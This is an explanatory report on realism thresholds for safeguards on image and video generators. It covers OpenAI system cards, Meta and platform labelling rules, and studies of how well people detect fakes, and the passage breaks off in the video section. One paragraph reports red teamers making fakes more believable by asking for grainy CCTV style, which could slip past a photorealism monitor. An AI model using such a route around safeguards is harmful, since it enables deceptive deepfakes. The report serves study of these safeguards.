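# Should safeguards on generative models tighten as their output becomes more realistic?

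## What does realism mean here, and what would it mean for safeguards to follow it?

Generative models are AI systems that produce images, video, audio or text on request. Synthetic media is images, video or audio that AI has made or altered. A deepfake is synthetic media that resembles real people, things or events and could pass as authentic. Because such material can mislead or injure people, developers, online platforms and lawmakers attach safeguards to it. A safeguard is any limit or duty on a model or its output, from a small "made with AI" notice to a refusal to produce the content. Some safeguards have a realism threshold, which means they start or tighten once output reaches a stated degree of realism. Whether such thresholds make sense depends partly on what "realism" means, and people use the word in several ways.

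Suppose three people ask an image generator for a picture of a well-known senator taking an envelope of cash in a car park. The first gets a newspaper-style cartoon. The second gets an image that looks like a photograph at first glance, but the senator has the wrong number of fingers. The third gets an image that nobody could tell from a press photograph. Should the developer make the generator treat the three requests differently? A natural first answer is to allow the cartoon and worry about the perfect fake, since viewers take a cartoon as comment and a photograph as evidence.

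The six-fingered image is harder to classify. In March 2023, AI images of Pope Francis in a designer puffer jacket and of Donald Trump under arrest went viral. Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images*, call these pictures "far from perfectly photorealistic" and point to distorted hands and faces and to shadows that do not match the objects casting them. Yet Peng, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Crafting Synthetic Realities*, report that the same pictures deceived many users. They studied what AI images contain and did not measure how many people believed them, so "many" is imprecise. Even so, a visibly flawed image can evidently deceive people who are not looking for flaws.

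### Realism and its relatives

Realism here means how hard it is for a person to tell an output from the real thing it imitates. Photorealism is realism where the real thing is a photograph or film. Likeness is how closely an output resembles one particular person, place or thing. Plausibility is whether what an output depicts could have happened, regardless of how well it is rendered. Capacity to deceive is how reliably a system, rather than a single picture, can make people believe false things, whether through appearance, argument, conversation or action.

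Each of these can occur without the others. A photorealistic image of strangers floating in mid-air, much like one that Peng and colleagues found on social media, looks like a photograph, but it resembles nobody in particular, shows something that could not have happened and would fool hardly anyone. An ink caricature of the Pope riding a rocket has only likeness, and a drawing of a stick figure missing a bus has only plausibility. A chatbot that introduces itself as a chatbot, then persuades a retiree over two weeks to fund a perpetual-motion machine, deceives without a picture or a resemblance to anyone, and its story is physically impossible.

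Virtual reality researchers have separated some of these in experiments. In *The Effect of Photorealism Consistency between the Virtual Hands and Environment*, Ogawa and Narumi (2026) distinguish how human-shaped a virtual body is, how photorealistic it is, and how much it resembles its user. They held shape and resemblance fixed and varied the rendering of virtual hands from realistic to cartoon to sketch for 117 headset owners. The style of the hands made no difference to how strongly people felt that the hands were their own, whereas earlier experiments had found that resemblance to the user did. A more photorealistic setting gave people a stronger sense of being there. Virtual hands are very different from a fake senator, and the results came from questionnaires, but the experiment gives some reason not to treat a finding about likeness as a finding about photorealism.

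Computer graphics has an older set of distinctions. Ferwerda (2003), in *Three Varieties of Realism in Computer Graphics*, set out three, which Post (2012), in *Comparing Integrators on Perceived Realism and Image Quality*, summarises:

- Physical realism: the image gives the eye the same visual stimulation as the scene, which requires accurate light values at every point.
- Photorealism: the image produces the same visual response as the scene. The light may differ, so long as a viewer cannot tell the result from a photograph.
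- Functional realism: the image provides the same visual information as the scene. Post's example is the drawing in a do-it-yourself manual.

Realism thresholds for images nearly always concern photorealism and leave out functional realism. The cartoon of the senator and the perfect fake both convey who did what and where, and if the accusation is false, it is false in both. Drawings can do some jobs better than photographs because, as Post notes, they can omit irrelevant detail and show viewpoints no camera could reach. When an image is dangerous because of the instructions it contains, a clean diagram may be more dangerous than a photograph.

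Photorealism also doesn't rise steadily with technical quality. In *Investigating the Effect of Prior Exposure and Fidelity on Quality and Realism*, Warsinke, Vergari and colleagues (2025) distinguish fidelity, an objective property of a digital copy, from perceived realism, the viewer's judgement. They showed 24 people virtual copies of a sweets box, a battery charger and a label printer. Sharper surface textures made the objects seem more real, but raising the geometric detail from about 100 polygons to about 40,000 improved ratings of quality and not of realism. The sample is small, but the result agrees with *A Taxonomy of Six Perceptual Cues Underlying Photorealism in 3D-Rendered Architectural Scenes*, a review of 41 studies by Grašić, Bernik and Cviljušac (2026). They conclude that viewers rely on a few learned cues, especially shadows, and that once those look right, extra physical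 accuracy often adds little. A rule that used resolution or polygon counts to measure realism would therefore be wrong fairly often.

Peng and colleagues also borrow Pouliot and Cowen's distinction between factual and psychological realism. Factual realism concerns the style of a message, specifically whether it avoids distortion and artificial construction. Psychological realism concerns whether viewers judge that the content looks plausible and could exist. *An Immersive Investment Game to Study Human-Robot Trust* illustrates a similar distinction with two examples. An animated series can show events that might well occur, even though it doesn't look photorealistic, while a science-fiction film can show unlikely events in which everything looks and sounds as it would if it existed.

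Photorealistic AI images on social media often show implausible scenes. Peng and colleagues examined 3,643 such images posted on Instagram and Twitter between July 2022 and August 2023. About three in five contained a surreal combination of people, objects or situations, while fewer than 9% had a visible production flaw. The images came from accounts that specialised in AI pictures, so the sample probably over-represents showpieces. Still, a threshold based only on how photographic an image looks would restrict the Pope on a skateboard (another image in their collection) as tightly as the Pope in a puffer jacket, even though only the puffer jacket image is known to have fooled people.

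### Measuring how real something looks

Kamali and colleagues measure photorealism by mixing AI images with real photographs and having people say which is which. By their definition, the less accurate people are, the more photorealistic the AI images are. This method comes from psychophysics, the branch of psychology that relates physical stimuli to what people perceive, and they chose it over the more obvious one of asking people whether an image looks real.

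Asking participants to sort images has advantages over asking them "Is the image photorealistic?" Two people may mean different things by the word, and participants may give the answer they think the researchers want, whereas sorting has right and wrong answers. Sorting also makes photorealism a matter of degree and ties the score to particular conditions. Kamali and colleagues varied how long people could look, from one second to no limit, and viewing time affected the results. An image's degree of photorealism therefore depends on how long people look at it, so a threshold would have to specify a viewing time.

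Under this definition, an image's photorealism score depends on the plausibility of the scene as well as the quality of the rendering. The same researchers list violations of physics and "sociocultural implausibilities", such as bathing suits at a funeral, among the signs that an image is generated. If a viewer correctly judges a flawless picture of the Pope on a skateboard to be fake because the scene is implausible, the image's score falls. Including plausibility may be fine for a rule meant to prevent deception, but anyone who wants to measure rendering alone will have to keep the subject matter constant.

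Suppose a viewer sees 100 fakes and 100 real photographs, and calls 60 of the fakes and 30 of the real photographs "fake". The hit rate is 60% and the false-alarm rate is 30%. Detection accuracy is the share of all items the viewer gets right. Here the viewer is right about 60 fakes and 70 real photographs out of 200 items, so the accuracy is 65%.

Accuracy is an imperfect measure because it mixes how well viewers can separate fakes from photographs with how ready they are to answer "fake", which is called response bias. If half the images are fake, a viewer who calls everything "fake" catches every fake but scores only 50%, the same as guessing at random. Accuracy also depends on the share of images that are fake. In a feed where 5 images in 100 are fake, someone who never suspects anything is 95% accurate.

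Signal detection theory, a standard tool for judgements made on uncertain evidence, separates the two. In its simplest version each image gives the viewer some impression of fakeness. The impressions from real photographs form one bell curve, those from fakes form another of the same width further along, and the viewer says "fake" whenever an impression passes a private cut-off. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d prime", is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formulas. For this task the main one is

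d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve: z(0.50) is 0, and proportions below a half give negative numbers. For the viewer above, d′ = z(0.60) − z(0.30) ≈ 0.25 − (−0.52) ≈ 0.78. A d′ of 0 means the viewer cannot separate the two kinds at all. Moving the cut-off changes both rates but leaves d′ where it was.

A tutorial from WISE, a statistics-teaching website, lists three pairs of rates that all give a d′ of about 1. Here they are beside the two viewers described earlier, with accuracy calculated for an equal mix of fakes and photographs.

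| Viewer | Fakes called "fake" | Real photographs called "fake" | Accuracy | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The worked example | 60% | 30% | 65% | 0.78 |
| Suspicious | 85% | 52% | 67% | about 1 |
| In between | 77% | 40% | 69% | about 1 |
| Trusting | 30% | 6.5% | 62% | about 1 |
| Calls everything "fake" | 100% | 100% | 50% | 0 (after a small standard correction, since z(1) is infinite) |

The trusting viewer is better at telling fakes from photographs than the viewer in the worked example, yet has lower accuracy and misses 70% of the fakes. People in an experiment know that some of the images are fake. In the study by Kamali and colleagues, participants at first called 63% of images fake, though this bias shrank after a few images. Someone scrolling through a feed hasn't been warned and probably behaves more like the trusting viewer. A safeguard threshold based on laboratory accuracy could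 therefore understate how often an image deceives people in ordinary use, even if the laboratory measured d′ perfectly.

### What a threshold would switch on

The usual safeguards, from the lightest to the heaviest as a user would feel them, are roughly these:

1. Provenance marking: metadata or a hidden watermark by which software can tell where a file came from. The user may notice nothing. Kamali and colleagues caution that watermarking is prone to error after slight changes such as cropping or compression.
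2. Labels: notices, which people can see or hear, that AI made or altered the content. Peng and colleagues found visible AI watermarks on only 1.5% of their Instagram images and 0.8% of those from Twitter.
3. Upload limits: restrictions on what users may feed in, for example a block on photographs of real people as starting material.
4. Consent checks: a demand for evidence that the person in the picture has agreed to it.
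5. Refusal: no output for that request.
6. Withheld release: the developer keeps a model or feature from the public, or offers it only to vetted customers.

Which safeguards are stricter depends on the use. A consent check is almost no burden to someone making an avatar of themselves, but it effectively blocks a satirist from depicting a senator, because the senator won't agree.

Whoever sets a threshold must also decide whether it applies to each output or to a whole model. If it applies to each output, the developer's software reads the request or scores the finished picture, and the safeguard depends on the result. The software might release the cartoon of the senator with a hidden watermark, add a label as well to the six-fingered picture, and block the perfect fake. If the threshold applies to a whole model, the developer tests how realistic the model's output can be. Once that passes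 the threshold, the safeguard covers everything the model makes, including cartoons.

Output-level rules better fit the intuition about the three pictures, but they are hard to run. Kamali and colleagues' measure needs a crowd of human judges for every image, and no commercial generator can wait for one. A developer has to use an automatic estimate instead, which risks the kind of mismatch that the geometric-detail result illustrates. Users can also improve a picture after the check. Kamali's team built software pipelines that regenerated faulty hands and faces, so a user may need only a few minutes of editing to turn the six-fingered senator into the perfect one.

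Model-level rules avoid checking every picture, but they require deciding what counts as the model's realism. To get 450 test images, Kamali and colleagues generated more than 3,000 and kept those that did not look artificial at first glance. In a second phase, they made at least 11 images from each of 39 prompts and used them all without selection. Comparing the two sets showed that human selection affects how well people detect the fakes. A model could therefore stay below a realism threshold when judged on its typical output but exceed it when judged on the best of fifty images. The best-of-fifty test seems more relevant to forgery, since a forger needs only one good picture. It would also cover a great deal of harmless material. In the main phase, people's accuracy on individual AI images ranged from 32% to 99%, so the same few generators produced both convincing fakes and obvious ones.

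The choice hardly arises when a developer publishes a model's weights, the learned numbers that anyone can then run on their own computer. Users can remove any filter that came with the download, so the developer can no longer count on checking individual outputs. The developer fully controls only the decision to release the model, which it has to make for the model as a whole.

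## Do developers and platforms already tighten rules for realistic output?

Developers and platforms already tighten rules for realistic output, but unevenly. YouTube, TikTok and Meta base their labelling requirements for AI content on whether it looks or sounds real. Companies that build generators often cite realism as a reason for safeguards, but their stricter restrictions mostly depend on who is in the picture, how old that person is and whether they consented.

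OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has changed its rules several times and explained them in system cards, which are documents in which a developer describes a model's risks, safeguards and safety test results.

### OpenAI from DALL·E 3 to Sora 2

OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes how the company tried to keep public figures out of the image generator's output altogether. ChatGPT refused some requests and rewrote others to remove the name, and a classifier, a program that sorts content into categories, checked the finished pictures. The safeguard applied to paintings as well as photographs. When a test prompt asked for a "masterful digital painting" of the basketball player LeBron James as a jockey, ChatGPT changed the name to "a professional basketball player". OpenAI tested 500 prompts asking for public figures, and none of the resulting images showed one. With 500 prompts from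 early users that had tended to produce public figures, about 0.7% did.

OpenAI did expect realism to matter more later, writing that concerns such as disinformation "may hit inflection points" as photorealism improved. It was developing monitoring to flag photorealistic images for review. But its red teamers, who try to defeat a system's safeguards before release, had already found that they could make an unconvincing fake more believable by asking for a different style, such as grainy black-and-white CCTV footage. Poor image quality presumably hides mistakes, and people expect security footage to look bad. A monitor designed to detect crisp, photographic detail could miss the more believable version.

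OpenAI's first public video generator had an explicit realism threshold. According to the *Sora System Card* (2024), users could turn a still image into a video unless the image showed a realistic child. Cartoon, animated and sketched children were allowed as long as the content was not sexual. OpenAI tested the classifier behind this rule on nearly 5,000 images. It missed only 34 of 1,589 realistic children, but it also flagged 323 of 1,050 fictitious ones, about 31%, even though the rule was meant to exempt them. OpenAI was deliberately cautious, which seems right where children are concerned.

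In the same card, OpenAI gave the example of a generated protest scene, which may be legitimate film-making but which someone could also present as a real current event. A realism threshold can't distinguish between these uses, because the scene is equally realistic in both.

In March 2025 OpenAI built a new image generator into ChatGPT, using its GPT-4o model. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) lists photorealism as one of three capabilities that brought new risks, along with the ability to transform uploaded images and to follow detailed instructions. Several rules depended on it:

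- Users could not edit uploaded pictures of photorealistic children, although they could ask for a photorealistic child from scratch, within OpenAI's other policies.
- OpenAI generally allowed violence in artistic or fictional work but tried to block photorealistic, graphic violence "in certain contexts".
- It allowed pictures of adult public figures but tried to block photorealistic ones of public figures who were minors.

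To enforce the rule on children, OpenAI trained a classifier to sort uploads into three groups: no photorealistic person, photorealistic adult and photorealistic child. On a test set of nearly 4,000 images, it found 97% of the photorealistic children, and 80% of the images it put in that group belonged there. On the simpler task of spotting any photorealistic person, it found 99%. Software can therefore apply a rough threshold to pictures of people. But the classifier recognises a photographic style and doesn't measure how photorealistic an image is, so it would probably put the six-fingered senator and the perfect fake in the same group.

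The GPT-4o tests also show that stricter refusals block more acceptable requests. For violent, abusive or hateful imagery, OpenAI compared its filters alone with a setup in which the chat model could also refuse. On prompts from human testers, adding the chat model's refusals raised the share handled safely from 91.4% to 95.2% but reduced the share of acceptable requests allowed from 91.7% to 79.5%.

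### More realistic images, looser rules on public figures

OpenAI relaxed its rule on public figures when it released the GPT-4o image generator, even though the generator could make more convincing pictures than DALL·E 3. Users could now generate images of adult public figures unless they opted out. A University of Technology Sydney commentary (UTS, 2025) objected that the tool had become more powerful and "less censored" at the same time, which worsened fears about deepfakes.

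In the addendum, OpenAI justified the change by citing educational, historical, satirical and political uses. Joanne Jang, who led OpenAI's work on model behaviour, gave more reasons in a blog post that week, *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (2025). OpenAI did not want to decide who was "important enough" to deserve protection, so it let anyone its models could depict opt out. Jang also argued that developers notice the harm a new tool might do but overlook the jokes, ideas and useful work that a ban prevents. OpenAI now had more precise technical controls, so it had less need for blanket refusals. The Decoder, a technology news site, also suggested a commercial motive, since competitors such as Elon Musk's xAI imposed fewer restrictions on images.

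Jang was defending the company's own decision, but the argument about precise controls is worth considering. If a developer can reliably block a sexual image of a senator while allowing a satirical one, it has less reason to block every image of senators, even as its pictures improve. How strict a rule should be would then depend partly on how well the filters work. The change shows that greater realism need not lead to a stricter rule. OpenAI introduced the limits on photorealistic children at the same time, so the change isn't evidence that it thought realism harmless.

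Six months later, OpenAI took the opposite approach to video. The *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) raises concerns about likeness and deception because the model could make "hyperrealistic" video and sound. OpenAI restricted uploads of images of photorealistic people and did not accept video uploads. It also refused to generate public figures from text and blocked other real people unless they had consented through its cameo feature. The consent check depended on a person's identity rather than on photorealism.

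| Release | Adult public figures | Rules that depended on realism |
|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3, October 2023 | Block in every style | Some refusals of misleading photorealistic images |
| Sora, December 2024 | Removal of names from prompts | Ban on uploads of realistic children, with cartoons exempt |
| GPT-4o images, March 2025 | Permission, with an opt-out | Ban on edits of photorealistic children; limits on photorealistic graphic violence |
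| Sora 2, September 2025 | Block on text-to-video | Restrictions on image uploads with a photorealistic person |

OpenAI no longer offers Sora. Its *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gives 26 April 2026 as the last day of the app and website, and 24 September 2026 as the end date for the interface that let other companies' software use the model. According to Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson attributed the closure to focus and growing demand for computing power, so it is not evidence of a safeguard.

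### "Heightened realism" in ChatGPT Images 2.0 and 2.5

OpenAI's two image releases of 2026 cite realism as a safety concern most openly. The *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (April 2026) names "heightened realism" as the new safety challenge because it could allow more convincing deepfakes. The *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) repeats the warning almost word for word, but with Images 2.0 as the less realistic earlier model.

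OpenAI added safeguards each time. It released Images 2.0 with an invisible watermark and a policy on biological risk, after an expert judged that a few of the model's images could help a novice with harmful tasks. For Images 2.5, it added SynthID, an invisible watermark from Google DeepMind, and a check that considers an uploaded picture and the written request together to catch malicious edits. OpenAI mentions no exemption for cartoons from any of these safeguards. It has treated realism as a property of the whole model, much like the model-level thresholds described earlier, but it hasn't stated a level at which any safeguard takes effect.

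To test Images 2.0, OpenAI wrote prompts designed to produce images that broke its rules on subjects such as sex and violence. An automated grader judged each image ten times, and the consensus was used as the final verdict. OpenAI then checked whether its prompt and image filters would have caught the images judged to break the rules. It ran the test in instant mode and in thinking mode, in which the system reasons and uses tools such as web search before it produces an image.

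| Images 2.0 test | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Images that broke the rules | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Rule-breaking images that the filters caught | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
| Rule-breaking images that the filters missed | 27 | 58 |
| Missed images as a share of all images | 0.9% | 0.8% |

The filters caught a smaller share of bad images in thinking mode, but a user would have seen about as many per request in either mode. In thinking mode the model often responded to a harmful request with a harmless picture, so the filters had fewer bad images to catch. These figures come from deliberate attempts to break the rules, so they are weak evidence about ordinary use. They also depend on the grader, because a bad image that it passed would not count as a miss.

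For Images 2.5, OpenAI compared two new models, Sunburst and Flare, with Images 2.0 on the same set of hostile prompts. Unsafe images got past the safeguards on 1.09% of prompts with Sunburst, 1.41% with Flare and 1.64% with Images 2.0. None of these differences was statistically significant, so the test is not firm evidence that the newer safeguards let fewer unsafe images through. The rate for Images 2.0 was only about 0.9% in April, so the two tests evidently differed and their results can't be combined to show a trend.

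Neither card contains a measure of realism. OpenAI could have run a sorting test like the one by Kamali and colleagues on each version and published the results. Without such a measure, outsiders can't tell how much more realistic Images 2.5 is than Images 2.0, or whether the added safeguards are in proportion to the increase. The safety results also don't separate photorealistic images from drawings. The nearest category in the Images 2.5 test is a mix that includes religious satire, attempts to bypass the safeguards and "fabricated or compromising depictions of real people". Unsafe images appeared for 1.64% of the prompts in that category with Sunburst and 2.08% with Images 2.0.

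This gap matters because the tests count every failure equally. Two models that each let through 1% of forbidden requests get the same score, even if one makes crude fakes and the other makes perfect ones. If OpenAI is right that realism makes deepfakes more dangerous, the second model is less safe. A developer could reply that it doesn't need to measure realism if it blocks forbidden content however realistic it looks. That is reasonable, but it means that safeguards depend on the content, and realism is mainly a reason to take more care over them.

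### Meta's rules follow consent

In July 2026 Meta, which owns Instagram, launched an image generator called Muse Image with a feature that let users tag any adult's public Instagram account and put that person in a picture. Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026) reported that Meta did not tell people when someone used their likeness, and that people who objected had to opt out. The advocacy group Public Citizen called the feature an "egregious invasion" of privacy, and the talent agency CAA demanded that Meta get consent first. Meta replied that it had protections against violent, sexual and defamatory images of real people.

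Bueno Rebolledo and Dey report in *Meta scraps AI image feature days after launch following privacy backlash* that Meta dropped the feature three days after Muse Image launched. The critics Axios quoted objected to the use of people's faces without permission, not to how real the pictures looked. Producing only cartoons would not have met CAA's demand for "clear, documented consent".

Meta's *How to create images and videos of yourself or others* now requires permission to use another person's likeness. Users of the Meta AI app and its video app, Vibes, can keep their likeness to themselves, share it with followers they approve or with followers they follow back, or open it to everyone. They are notified when someone posts a video that includes them, and they can delete it. Meta makes no exception for style, so a cartoon of a friend as an astronaut needs the same permission as a lifelike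 video. Meta's *Introducing Muse Image and Muse Video* (2026) also describes an invisible watermark on images that people make with Muse Image in the Meta AI app and on its website, with no stated condition about how realistic the images look.

### Labels on YouTube, TikTok and Meta

Platforms that host other people's content use realism much more directly in their rules. When YouTube introduced its disclosure rule in March 2024, its *How we're helping creators disclose altered or synthetic content* defined realistic content as content "a viewer could easily mistake for a real person, place, scene, or event". That is close to this report's definition of realism, but YouTube leaves uploaders to judge whether their videos meet it.

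YouTube's *Disclosing use of GenAI content* currently requires creators to disclose AI content that makes a real person appear to say or do something they didn't, alters footage of a real event or place, or shows a realistic scene that never occurred. YouTube's examples include a video of a public figure stealing something they did not steal, so a lifelike clip of the senator taking the envelope would need a label if that never happened. YouTube exempts unrealistic content and minor edits, such as beauty filters, colour correction, captions and sharpening.

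The exemptions show that YouTube means more by "realistic" than photographic quality. Its examples of unrealistic content include someone riding a unicorn through a fantasy world and someone floating in space in front of a green screen. Both could look exactly like real footage, so YouTube must be exempting them because they are implausible. This avoids labels on obvious fantasy, but it works only if viewers agree with the uploader about what is impossible.

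Two other parts of YouTube's policy apply regardless of how realistic the output is. Creators must disclose AI-generated music when it is the main focus of a video, and they may clone their own voice for narration or dubbing without disclosing it. The voice exemption makes sense if YouTube's concern is whether viewers are misled about who is speaking.

In its April community guidelines, TikTok (2024) required labels on AI-generated or edited media with "realistic-appearing scenes or people". Fortune (2024) reported that TikTok's policy had been to encourage labels on other AI content but not require them. TikTok (2025) still required labels on realistic AI content in November 2025, and said that more than 1.3 billion videos had been labelled so far. Partnership on AI's case study *How TikTok launched new AI labeling policies to prevent misleading content* lists where to draw the line for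 labelling among the challenges TikTok faced.

Meta's threshold for ordinary posts also depends on the medium. On Facebook, Instagram and Threads, Meta may require a label on photorealistic video and realistic-sounding audio, but not on still images. A lifelike video of people walking around an outdoor market needs a label, while a cartoon-style landscape video doesn't. None of the three still pictures of the senator would need one, including the perfect fake, and the rule would not have covered the picture of the Pope in a puffer jacket.

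| Platform | What creators must label | What is exempt |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube | Realistic AI content that invents or meaningfully alters people, places or events; AI music as the main focus | Fantasy, animation, minor edits, clones of the creator's own voice |
| TikTok | AI content with realistic images, audio or video | AI content that does not look or sound realistic |
| Meta, ordinary posts | Photorealistic video and realistic-sounding audio | All still images; cartoon-style video |

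The same clip can therefore be subject to different rules on different platforms. If a cookery teacher films a real lesson and narrates it with a clone of their own voice, YouTube requires no disclosure, but Meta's list of content that needs a label includes a reel with a realistic AI voiceover.

For adverts, Meta has used a graduated labelling rule that does cover still images. Bizcommunity described three levels. Adverts with minor AI edits and no photorealistic person got no label. Those with significant changes got one, either beside the word "Sponsored" or behind a menu. If Meta's AI tools added a photorealistic human, the label had to appear prominently next to "Sponsored". Only realism in people made the label more prominent, so an advert showing a photorealistic kitchen that doesn't exist could have its label behind the menu.

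Rules that depend on creators' honesty are weak because someone who wants a fake to pass as real has good reason not to label it. Platforms therefore add automatic detection, which mostly looks for evidence of AI origin. YouTube may label a video that was made with its own AI tools, that carries provenance metadata, or in which its systems detect AI content. Meta may label a still image that carries an AI signal even though the person posting it had no duty to label it. YouTube's automatic labels can also apply to animation, and photorealism affects only where the label appears. A photorealistic video may get a label on the player, while an animated one may get it in the expanded description, which a viewer has to open.

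## How well can people tell synthetic images and video from real ones?

People usually do better than chance at telling synthetic images and video from real ones, but not well enough to be relied on. Average accuracy in the experiments below ranges from about 51% to 85%. Much of the variation comes from the generator used, the subject of the fakes and the design of the test. People catch about half or fewer of the fakes made by the most convincing recent generators.

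### The evidence up to 2024

In their meta-analysis *As good as chance*, Diel and colleagues combined the results of 56 papers, with 86,155 participants in total. They searched for papers in June and October 2024.

| Medium | Average accuracy | Interval | Results pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 53.2% | 42.1% to 64.6% | 18 |
| Video | 57.3% | 47.8% to 66.6% | 26 |
| Audio | 62.1% | 38.2% to 83.2% | 8 |
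| Text | 52.0% | 37.4% to 65.9% | 15 |
| All | 55.5% | 48.9% to 62.1% | 67 |

The interval is the range of true averages that fit the data reasonably well. Every interval in the table includes 50%, so people may on average do no better than guess. Diel and colleagues conclude that performance is "consistently at chance level", which is stronger than their figures support, since the overall interval includes 62% as well as 50%. An average near 55% could mean that everyone was guessing, or that people did well against some fakes and badly against others. The individual experiments fit the second explanation much better.

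The meta-analysis also gives an odds ratio of 0.64, which Diel and colleagues convert to a 39% chance of detecting a deepfake (0.64 divided by 1.64). This seems inconsistent with an accuracy of 55.5%. Response bias probably explains the difference, since people who tend to answer "real" get most of the real items right and miss many of the fakes.

These figures are now old. Diel and colleagues last searched for papers before OpenAI released Sora or the GPT-4o image generator, and many of the papers they found must have used fakes made years earlier.

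### What makes an AI image convincing

Kamali and colleagues ran a much larger experiment than most, in which 50,444 visitors to a public website gave 749,828 judgements between February and August 2024. Most of the findings come from the main phase, in which 37,568 people judged 149 real photographs and 450 AI images. On average, they correctly identified 76% of the AI images and 74% of the photographs. The researchers left out 68 AI images and 4 photographs that more than 90% of people had judged correctly, so these averages are for the less obvious images.

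Simple pictures were somewhat harder to judge. People correctly identified 72.7% of AI portraits and 77.2% of full-body AI images of one person. A portrait's blurred background and plain pose leave less room for visible AI mistakes, and photographers retouch real portraits so often that they look artificial too. Kamali and colleagues conclude that detection gets easier as scenes get more complex, but their averages don't rise steadily. People identified 76.2% of AI images of posed groups but only 73.4% of those of candid groups, the most complex scenes.

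Viewing time, which the website varied at random, had a larger effect. People who saw an AI image for one second were right 72% of the time, compared with 77% at five seconds and 82% at twenty. The share of AI images on which people did no better than guessing fell from 43% at one second to 17% at twenty. For real photographs, extra time stopped helping after about five seconds. A real photograph rarely contains anything that proves it is real, so people have less to find by looking longer.

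Kamali and colleagues then labelled the flaws in the 218 AI images that fewer than 80% of people had caught. Average accuracy was nearly the same for images with anatomical flaws, such as odd fingers (65.0%), stylistic flaws, such as waxy skin (64.9%), and functional flaws, such as a rucksack strap that melts into a jacket (64.1%). But about a third of the images with functional flaws fooled people nearly half the time, compared with just over a fifth of those with anatomical or stylistic flaws. Looking longer also improved accuracy most for images with functional flaws. People seem to check bodies first, since 61% of their written comments mentioned anatomy and 21% mentioned functional flaws, even though functional flaws were more common in this set.

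The researchers compared their hand-picked AI images with 482 new, unselected ones made from 39 of the same prompts. The hand-picked images were harder to detect than 84% of the new ones. But for 21 of the 39 prompts, the best of the 11 to 24 new images was at least as convincing as the hand-picked one. A forger with a good prompt therefore has a fair chance of getting a fake as convincing as the hand-picked images from a couple of dozen attempts, provided they can recognise it.

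### In something like a social media feed

Visitors to that website had come to test themselves and were shown the right answer after each image. Cooke, Edwards and colleagues (2024), in *As Good as a Coin Toss*, tried to match ordinary browsing more closely. They asked 1,276 people in North America to scroll through images and short clips at the pace they would use on social media. The researchers gave no feedback and did not reveal how many items were fake.

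Participants' accuracy was 51.2% overall, with 49.4% for images and 50.7% for silent video. They correctly identified 64.6% of authentic items but only 38.8% of synthetic ones. They called real items fake almost as often (35%) as they called fakes fake (39%), so they could hardly tell the two apart (d′ of about 0.1), and they leaned towards answering "real". The d′ is approximate because it includes clips with sound, for which participants chose between four answers.

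People were least accurate on images of human faces (46.6%) and most accurate on landscapes (54.7%). They judged the same 30 clips correctly 55.9% of the time with sound and 50.7% without. Cooke and colleagues suggest that platforms stop muting videos automatically when the risk of deception is high, as with political clips before an election. This would make fakes a little easier to catch without changing the videos, because detection depends partly on how they are shown.

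All the fakes predate 2024, and the synthetic faces came from generative adversarial networks, an older type of generator. The next study found that faces from newer generators fooled people less often.

### Newer image generators

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, tested 1,664 people on portraits that ChatGPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3 had produced in July 2025. Each generator wrote a description of a real photograph and then made a new portrait from that description. The average score was 85.2%, and half the participants scored 90% or more. Among phone users, the cues associated with higher scores were skin and surface texture and a painting-like look. Phone users detected 80% of ChatGPT-4o's portraits and 88% of Imagen 3's.

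The high scores don't show that people have learned to spot AI faces. Kim and Kim caution against that conclusion because they tested only one set of pictures at one time. Participants had volunteered for an online game that awarded them a title, and had practised on four images with feedback. The two generators may simply have had a recognisable style. Still, the scores suggest that a newer generator isn't necessarily more photorealistic on every subject.

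Accuracy fell with age, by about 0.6 percentage points a year on phones and 0.2 on computers. At those rates, a 60-year-old would score about 18 points below a 30-year-old on a phone and about 7 points below on a computer. People chose their own device, so the phone itself may not explain the difference. Still, an image that young adults on computers recognize as synthetic could easily pass as real among older people on phones.

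Faces are only one use of image generators. In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) studied the kind of photographs people submit in small disputes, such as pictures of cracked screens, mouldy food, dented cars and receipts. They collected 200 real examples, had GPT-4o write a prompt from each, gave the prompts to six generators, and used every resulting picture. The 136 participants, none recruited for forensic expertise, correctly told real pictures from synthetic ones 64.8% of the time.

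| Generator | Fakes that people caught |
|---|---|
| Qwen-Image-Plus | 93.0% |
| Hunyuan-Image-3.0 | 83.1% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image | 62.4% |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 52.5% |
| Flux-2-Max | 51.0% |
| Gemini-3-Pro-Image | 48.5% |

All six generators worked from nearly the same prompts, so this is unusually clear evidence that people's ability to spot synthetic images depends on the generator. It also gives some support to model-level thresholds, because a test with ordinary people can separate the weakest models from the strongest. But the top three generators, which come from different companies, are within four points of each other. If others catch up, a threshold would soon cover nearly every leading model and no longer help a regulator decide which of them needs stricter safeguards. OpenAI has also released image generators that it describes as more realistic than GPT-Image-1.5's generation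 of models, so that figure may already overstate how well people can spot synthetic images.

Tan and colleagues describe the results for Flux-2-Max and Gemini-3-Pro-Image as indistinguishable from chance. That is true of the percentages but slightly misleading about what people can see. A score of 50% on fakes would mean pure guessing only if people also called half of the real photographs fake. They called 48.5% of the Gemini pictures fake but only 35.8% of the real photographs, which gives a d′ of about 0.3. People can therefore tell the two apart slightly better than chance, though this ability is very low and useless for settling an insurance claim.

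### Newer video generators

Video gives viewers more to check, because objects have to move properly as well as look right. In Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), *Synthetic Realities*, 87 people each judged 36 silent clips, half of them real, and were right 60% of the time overall. They spotted 79% of the synthetic clips animated from a still image, 49% of those that extended real footage beyond the edges of the frame, and 43% of those generated from text alone.

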